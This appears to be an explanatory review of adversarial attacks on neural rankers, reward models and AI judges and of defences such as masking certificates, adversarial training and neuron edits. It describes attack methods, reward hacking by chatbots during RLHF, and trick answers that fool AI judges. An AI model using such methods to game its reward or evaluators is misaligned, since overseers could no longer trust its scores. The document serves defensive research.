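Liu and colleagues attacked rankers on TREC DL 2019 in four ways, each changing at most 5% of a passage. Keyword stuffing adds the query's words. Semantic collision adds generated text that the model wrongly treats as relevant. PAT adds a trigger phrase designed to fit its context, and PRADA replaces words. The rankers were BERT and BGE, a widely used retrieval model that represents texts as vectors.

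The paper labels its figures "defense success rate" but discusses them as attack success. The second reading must be right, since the undefended BERT has some of the highest figures. These are the results for the top ten, in per cent:

| Ranker | Keyword stuffing | Collision | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 92.9 | 51.2 | 29.3 | 78.6 |
| BERT, PGD training | 73.8 | 75.6 | 31.7 | 38.1 |
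| BERT, trained on PAT attacks | 57.1 | 43.9 | 26.8 | 31.0 |
| BERT, 30% masked | 64.3 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 38.1 |
| BERT, 60% masked | 33.3 | 22.0 | 14.6 | 33.3 |
| BERT, 90% masked | 11.9 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 23.8 |
| BGE, no defence | 97.6 | 68.3 | 31.7 | 35.7 |
| BGE, 30% masked | 83.3 | 36.9 | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| BGE, 60% masked | 14.3 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| BGE, 90% masked | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Masking lowered the success of every attack in this table, usually by more when more words were masked. The PGD baseline, which trains on perturbed word vectors, halved PRADA's success but made semantic collisions more successful. It also lowered BERT's clean MRR@10 from 0.871 to 0.826. Training on PAT attacks hardly helped against PAT, but it did slightly better against PRADA than masking 30% or 60% of the words.

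Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/41 or 1/42, which suggests about 42 attacks per cell. One attack would change a percentage by 2.4 points, so small differences mean little. Even zero successes in 42 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%. In a second set of results, for the top 20, masking 60% or 90% of the words gave BERT no protection against PAT.

It is also unclear what counts as success. Several rates are lower for the top 20 than for the top ten, even though the top 20 is easier to reach, so the two sets of rates cannot simply measure how often the same passages reached each cutoff.

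At 90% masking, a 58-word passage keeps only six visible words. Liu and colleagues' tables give clean results only for 30% and 60% masking. RanMASK's results suggest that the damage depends on the task. With 90% of words masked, it still classified news articles by topic with 91.1% accuracy, but its accuracy in classifying short film reviews by sentiment fell to 49.6%, no better than guessing. BGE's row of zeros is hard to interpret without its effectiveness at the same masking rate.

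The paper's introduction also says that RobustMask reduced PRADA's success rate from 57.4% to 16.7%. Neither figure appears in the attack tables. The 57.4% figure equals CertDR's published rate on certified passage lists.

### Inserted words fall outside the certificate

In three of the four attacks, Liu and colleagues put the new text at the start of the passage and cut the same number of words from the end. They treat this as word replacement, but it shifts every remaining word. Adding three words to the front of a 58-word passage, about 5% of the text, can change the word at every position, so a certificate for a few replaced words would not apply.

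Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word voids any certificate of this type. They delete random words instead of masking them, so the text keeps no trace of where the words stood. If the deletion removes an inserted word, the remaining text could equally have come from the original. Their certificates for classifiers therefore cover insertions, deletions and replacements. On long satirical and genuine news articles, with 95% of words deleted, CERT-ED had 92.07% accuracy and a median certificate of eight edits, compared with 90.10% and seven replacements for RanMASK.

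### Errors in proofs and programs

A certificate is reliable only if its proof and the program that issues it are correct. RanMASK's published results contain an error that is detectable from the masking rate. If 40% of the words are masked, any given word is visible in 60% of the copies, so an attacker who alters it could change 60% of the votes, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. Vote shares alone therefore cannot certify even one altered word at this rate, yet Zeng and colleagues report a median of one certified word.

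RanMASK's pseudocode explains the result because it raises the number of altered words until the test fails, then returns the number that failed instead of the last one that passed. RobustMask's pseudocode contains the same loop. Huang and colleagues reran RanMASK on the same news dataset and found medians of two words at 80% masking and four at 90%, compared with three and five in the original paper. *MaskPure* (2024), which follows a similar procedure, reports a median of one word with only 10% masked.

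Certificates for images have failed in similar ways. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) refutes an earlier smoothing method with an example in which the certified region around one point contains another point with a different label. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a simple classifier for which rounding errors produce false certificates, and proposes a corrected procedure.

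*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in a certifier that compares the highest class score with the others. The program should have excluded only the predicted class from the comparison, but it excluded every class tied for the highest score. Brau and colleagues report that one demonstration with this software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 limit of 1.58, while attacks within that limit succeeded on an even larger share.

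Attacking certified inputs is an easy way to catch such errors. PRADA replaces words in place, so Liu and colleagues could have used it to attack the lists they certified.

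## Transfer between attacks: adversarially trained retrievers, rerankers and reward models

PIAT's training and test attacks both came from PRADA, so its results don't show how well it resists other kinds of edit. In February 2026, Tamber and colleagues measured transfer between attacks for retrievers, rerankers and the reward models used to help train chatbots. Training against small edits gave little protection against inserted text. Combining several kinds of training gave the broadest protection, but a long enough search still found a successful attack on most texts.

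### One failure test for three kinds of model

A reward model scores a chatbot's response to a prompt. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person chose one and rejected the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

Retrievers, rerankers and reward models all give a text a single score for a given query or prompt, so the same definition of failure applies to all three: the model scores a worse text above a better one. In search, this means scoring an irrelevant passage above a relevant one. For a reward model, it means scoring the rejected response above the chosen one. Chatbot failures are harder to define because someone must first decide which of countless possible answers count as harmful or wrong.

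Outsiders attack a search engine by editing or adding pages, whereas the attack on a reward model comes from the chatbot in training. RLHF reinforces anything that raises the score, so the chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

### Five attacks and a long search

Three of the attacks make many small edits. Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words. Gradient-guided swaps use the model's gradients to pick replacement words, which requires full access to the model. Language-model swaps use a second model to suggest words that fit the context. These attacks start from an irrelevant passage or a rejected response, and they succeed if the passage ranks first or the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one.

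The other two attacks insert text. One adds the user's query to an irrelevant passage and succeeds if the passage then ranks first. The other adds an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement, to a relevant passage or chosen response and succeeds if the score rises at all. Because the goals differ, a 20% success rate for inserted sentences cannot be compared directly with a 95% rate for word swaps.

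For the small-edit attacks, Tamber and colleagues ran a search of up to 512 steps. Each step tried 16 edits on each of 16 versions of the text, scored all 256 results, and kept the best. An attack that never succeeded counts as 512 steps in the averages.

Enough edits can replace a short passage completely. In one example, 113 language-model swaps moved a passage about trees to first place for a query asking whether caffeine is a narcotic. By then, the second half of the passage was garbled text about coffee, arguably closer to the query than trees. Some successful attacks may therefore reflect a real change in relevance, so an attack success rate of zero would not be a sensible goal.

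### Five training methods and their combination

All the models learn from an ordinary loss that rewards scoring a relevant passage above seven irrelevant ones, or a chosen response above a rejected one. Each method adds a term to this loss.

Training on simple edits, on gradient-guided swaps or on inserted sentences uses the same penalty. It makes one altered copy of each text and computes

penalty = max(0, score of altered text − score of original text)²

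If an edit raises the score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25. If the score falls, there is no penalty. Insertion training for search models also adds queries to irrelevant passages and penalises the model if such a passage outscores the relevant one.

PGD training shifts the word embeddings by one gradient step within an ℓ2 limit and adds the loss on the shifted embeddings to the training objective. Paraphrase training penalises the squared difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase.

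The combined method applies PGD to every training text and also makes one change, chosen at random from a simple edit, a gradient-guided swap or an insertion. Tamber and colleagues left out paraphrasing because it had added little robustness. Making only one change per text takes much less computation than running a full attack. Combined training of a reward model with 3 billion parameters took about nine hours on four GPUs.

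### What transfers and what does not

The table gives attack success rates for a 0.6-billion-parameter reranker, with the average number of steps in brackets. Effectiveness is nDCG over the first ten results, averaged across 12 test collections and multiplied by 100.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Inserted query | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
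| Ordinary | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% | 3.08% | 61.5 |
| Simple edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% | 3.05% | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% | 2.96% | 61.5 |
| PGD | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% | 3.29% | 62.2 |
| Insertions | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.20% | 0.03% | 61.9 |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% (114) | 98.3% (55) | 94.5% (88) | 21.1% | 2.57% | 62.3 |
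| Combined | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.32% | 0.03% | 62.4 |

Protection carried over among the small-edit attacks. Training on simple edits more than doubled the steps that a simple-edit attack needed and also slowed both kinds of swap attack. But attacks that inserted sentences succeeded slightly more often, and at a weaker training setting their success rate rose to 28.9%. Training on insertions nearly eliminated successful insertion attacks of both kinds, while also making the reranker slightly easier to fool with small edits.

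A likely reason is that the two kinds of attack produce such different inputs. A penalty on small edits trains the model to give less weight to misspellings and odd substitutions, but an inserted sentence consists of ordinary words in ordinary order.

Combined training protected against both kinds of attack, but much better against inserted sentences, whose success rate fell from 21.1% to 0.32%. Gradient-guided swaps still succeeded in 275 of 291 attacks (94.5%), down from 285 (97.9%), though they needed more steps. The average rose from 62 to 151 steps, or from about 52 to about 130 without the failed attacks, which count as 512 steps each.

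After combined training, gradient-guided swaps still succeeded every time against the retriever, and the steps needed rose only from 16 to 24. The success rate of inserted sentences fell from 31.2% to 10.4%. Combined training helped the reward model more, cutting the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 95.3% to 64.7% and of simple edits from 93.3% to 62.7%, although language-model swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time. Insertion training also slowed small-edit attacks on reward models but not on rerankers, and the reason for this difference is unclear.

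### Why small attack budgets flatter a defence

Suppose an attack needs 100 steps to fool a model before adversarial training and 200 steps afterwards. Training cuts the measured success rate from 100% to zero if the test stops at 150 steps, but leaves it at 100% if the test allows 512.

Tamber and colleagues demonstrated this effect by attacking a retriever with simple edits before and after strong training on the same kind of edit:

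| Search | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 steps, 64 candidates each | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to 512 steps, 256 candidates each | 99.7% | 78.0% |

The larger search defeats the trained retriever in more than three-quarters of cases. It can score about 131,000 candidates, 16 times as many as the smaller search, which makes the defence look almost complete when used alone.

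An outsider who can only submit pages and watch the results could hardly make 131,000 attempts unnoticed, so the smaller search may better represent such attacks on a search engine. Someone with a copy of the model has no such limit. A very large budget can also hide progress. Against the retriever, for example, gradient-guided swaps always succeeded but needed 50% more steps. Reporting the number of steps along with the success rate avoids both problems.

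More compute also helps the defender, but apparently less than it helps the attacker. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares the compute used to adversarially train text classifiers with the compute an attacker then needs to succeed against them. For every model size in the study, the attacker's compute grew more slowly than the defender's. The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models, so it might eventually reverse.

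### Robustness without a loss of effectiveness

Adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers, but most of these text models stayed as effective or improved. Combined training raised the reranker's average from 61.5 to 62.4 and the retriever's from 57.0 to 57.7. On two preference benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%, while an 8-billion-parameter version's rose from 66.9% to 67.8%.

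Tamber and colleagues also report that most of the adversarially trained models had a lower loss on unaltered held-out data than models given ordinary training. This is partly due to how they chose the training strengths. For each method, they aimed to set the medium strength to the value with the lowest loss on those data, and they looked for weaker and stronger settings that still beat ordinary training. The results therefore show that adversarial training can lower the loss at some settings, but not that it generally does.

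The separate benchmarks are stronger evidence because they were not used to choose the settings. The combined reranker improved on 10 of the 12 collections. More than half of the total gain came from two of them, Climate-FEVER (claims about climate change) and Touché (arguments on disputed questions). The study does not report how much effectiveness varies between training runs, so the gain of 0.9 points may be partly luck, but the result is still good evidence against a large loss of effectiveness.

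PGD may account for much of the gain. On its own, it raised the reranker's effectiveness to 62.2 at medium strength and 62.8 at high strength, the best result of all. But attacks that inserted queries succeeded against the high-strength model 4.86% of the time, compared with 3.08% after ordinary training.

As of early December 2026, no other group seems to have published a replication of these experiments.

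### Effects on reward hacking and chatbot quality

Tamber and colleagues used their reward models to train chatbots with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting from the original chatbot's word probabilities, because large drift often accompanies reward hacking. The team tried penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.02. Chatbots tended to drift most when trained with the ordinary reward model and least when trained with the most strongly defended one.

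An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the larger chatbots' answers to 1,774 prompts. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for the chatbot named first, and the rest were ties. "Defended" means that the reward model had combined training at medium strength.

| Comparison | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model vs no RLHF | 55.5 / 39.2 | 52.5 / 40.3 |
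| Defended reward model vs no RLHF | 57.5 / 38.4 | 55.4 / 37.4 |
| Defended vs ordinary reward model | 46.3 / 42.6 | 46.1 / 39.9 |

The judge preferred the chatbots trained with the defended reward model, by a statistically significant but small margin. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average advantage was 0.07 with the weaker penalty and 0.10 with the stronger one.

The defended reward model may have produced better chatbots because it resisted reward hacking better, but it was also slightly more accurate on ordinary preferences, which could explain the improvement by itself. Results from the high-strength reward model favour the first explanation. Its accuracy was barely above the ordinary model's (67.1% against 66.9%) and its loss on clean data was slightly higher, yet the judge rated its chatbots about as highly as those from the medium-strength model. Lower drift is only indirect evidence,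 since a chatbot can also drift because it is improving.

Larger reward models are not necessarily harder to fool. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on 26 million preference pairs, with no known adversarial training. Simple edits fooled the 1-billion-weight version on 86.0% of texts, the 3-billion version on 57.3%, and the 8-billion version on 84.0%. The 3-billion version resisted gradient-guided swaps about as well as the reward model with combined training, so a large amount of ordinary data can sometimes protect a model as well as adversarial training does.

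### Letting a language model search for flaws

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replaced small edits with whole responses written to exploit a reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, has four steps:

1. Use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low.
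2. Keep the responses on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each of these with an ordinary response, label the ordinary one as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data.
4. Retrain the reward model from scratch and repeat.

The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human judges confirmed its success in 79% to 100% of the sampled cases, compared with at most 20% for a synonym attack. One model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly or not at all from one reward model to another, so a defence based on one model's flaws may not cover another's.

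After two rounds of retraining, the attack stopped working. Chatbots trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. In a synthetic version of the experiment, Bukharin and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judgement so that they could measure reward hacking more directly than by drift. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, three times as many as ordinary RLHF.

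The method misses any bad response that both reward models score highly. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting chatbots worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the examples. They did not test whether the retrained models resist other strong attacks.

Variety in training examples matters for AI judges too. Some judges compare an answer with a reference solution and return only "yes" or "no", and many of them accept an empty opening phrase as a correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added 20,000 such phrases, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. False acceptances of trick answers absent from the training data fell to nearly zero in most tests, and agreement with human judges remained high. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested one of these judges on newly found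 trick answers, and it wrongly accepted about 2% to 10% of them. The paper also found that training on a more varied set of examples can transfer much better.

A training attack can also adapt as the reward model improves. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), a generator turns correct steps of mathematical reasoning into subtly wrong ones, and a reward model learns to catch them. The paper reports that other models were 3.4 points more accurate on average when guided by this reward model than by the best competing one. Simple averages of the main mathematics scores for four solvers give a smaller gain of about 2.3 points. These experiments measure how well the reward model helps other models solve problems, but don't test how well it resists a new attacker.

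### Correcting 128 neurons

Adversarial training normally adjusts all of a model's weights. In *Stop Hardening Everything*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose group also developed PIAT, argue that a small number of neurons cause much of a ranker's vulnerability, and that correcting those neurons is more efficient.

The method begins with 500 pairs of original and attacked passages. For every neuron in the ranker's feed-forward layers, it measures how much the attack changes the neuron's output, and weights this change by the output's influence on the ranking loss. It then picks 128 neurons one at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of

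0.7 × vulnerability − 0.3 × similarity to the most similar neuron already chosen

The number of neurons that can be chosen is limited, so the second term avoids choosing ones that fail on the same passages. Finally, a small gradient update changes the weights of the chosen neurons so that they respond to an attacked passage as they do to the original. Liu and colleagues call this training-free, which is true only in the sense that it doesn't retrain the whole model.

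The table shows results against two attacks. MARA uses gradients to find vulnerable words and then changes the passage at several levels, while FSAP uses a large language model to write sentences that promote the passage. Every defence that needs attacked examples used only examples from MARA, so FSAP was unseen. The ranker is monoBERT, the data are MS MARCO passages, and an attack succeeds if it raises the passage's position at all. SNS is an earlier method that regularises sensitive neurons.

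| Defence | Clean MRR@10 | Success, seen attack | Success, unseen attack | MRR@10, unseen attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.383 | 95.3% | 98.5% | 0.285 |
| CertDR | 0.321 | 59.2% | 68.8% | 0.271 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.375 | 58.2% | 67.5% | 0.310 |
| PIAT | 0.386 | 48.3% | 59.1% | 0.338 |
| SNS | 0.372 | 43.2% | 54.7% | 0.342 |
| Neuron edit | 0.388 | 39.2% | 47.6% | 0.351 |

The neuron edit did best on every measure and took 0.4 hours, compared with 15 hours for PIAT. Plain adversarial training again lowered clean MRR, while PIAT raised it slightly, though not consistently. When the training attack was FSAP, PIAT's clean MRR was 0.380 and the neuron edit's was 0.382, both just below the undefended ranker's 0.383.

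The drop in protection between the seen and unseen columns overstates or understates transfer if one attack is stronger than the other. Comparing FSAP's success rates when the defence had and hadn't trained on it avoids this problem. FSAP succeeded against PIAT 50.4% of the time when PIAT had trained on FSAP, and 59.1% when PIAT had trained on MARA. Against the neuron edit, the rates were 41.8% and 47.6%. Without a defence, FSAP succeeded about 98% of the time, so both methods kept most of their protection against FSAP even when they had not trained on it.

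This transfer is much better than Tamber and colleagues found between small edits and inserted text. MARA's changes are not limited to single words, which may have prepared the rankers for FSAP's sentences. The studies also used different attacks, models and definitions of success, and neither tested the other's defences. Nobody yet knows how well PIAT or the neuron edit would withstand a 512-step search.

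The corrected neurons also contribute to ranking quality. In a test with FSAP as the seen attack, switching them off entirely lowered clean MRR to 0.372, and the attack still succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 41.8% after the correction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of neurons may be biased towards the attack that produced the 500 examples, and that new weak points may emerge when attackers adapt.

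A similar edit works on reward models. A typical reward model's last layer computes the score w · h from the response's internal representation h and a weight vector w. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) took pairs in which the model preferred a flawed response, such as legal advice without its necessary caveats, and computed the average difference between the representations of the flawed and good responses. They did this for the three or four kinds of flaw that each model handled worst. Removing the part of w that lies along these average differences would stop the features shared by the flawed responses from affecting the score. They subtracted between 1.1 and 2.5 times that part, depending on the model, so these features lower the score instead of raising it.

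Across eight reward models, the edit raised the average share of pairs in which the good response scored higher than the bad one. For the targeted flaws, the share rose from 62% to 86%, compared with 70% after fine-tuning on the same kind of examples. For other flaws, it rose from 80% to 81%, compared with 82% after fine-tuning, so the edit's large advantage did not transfer.
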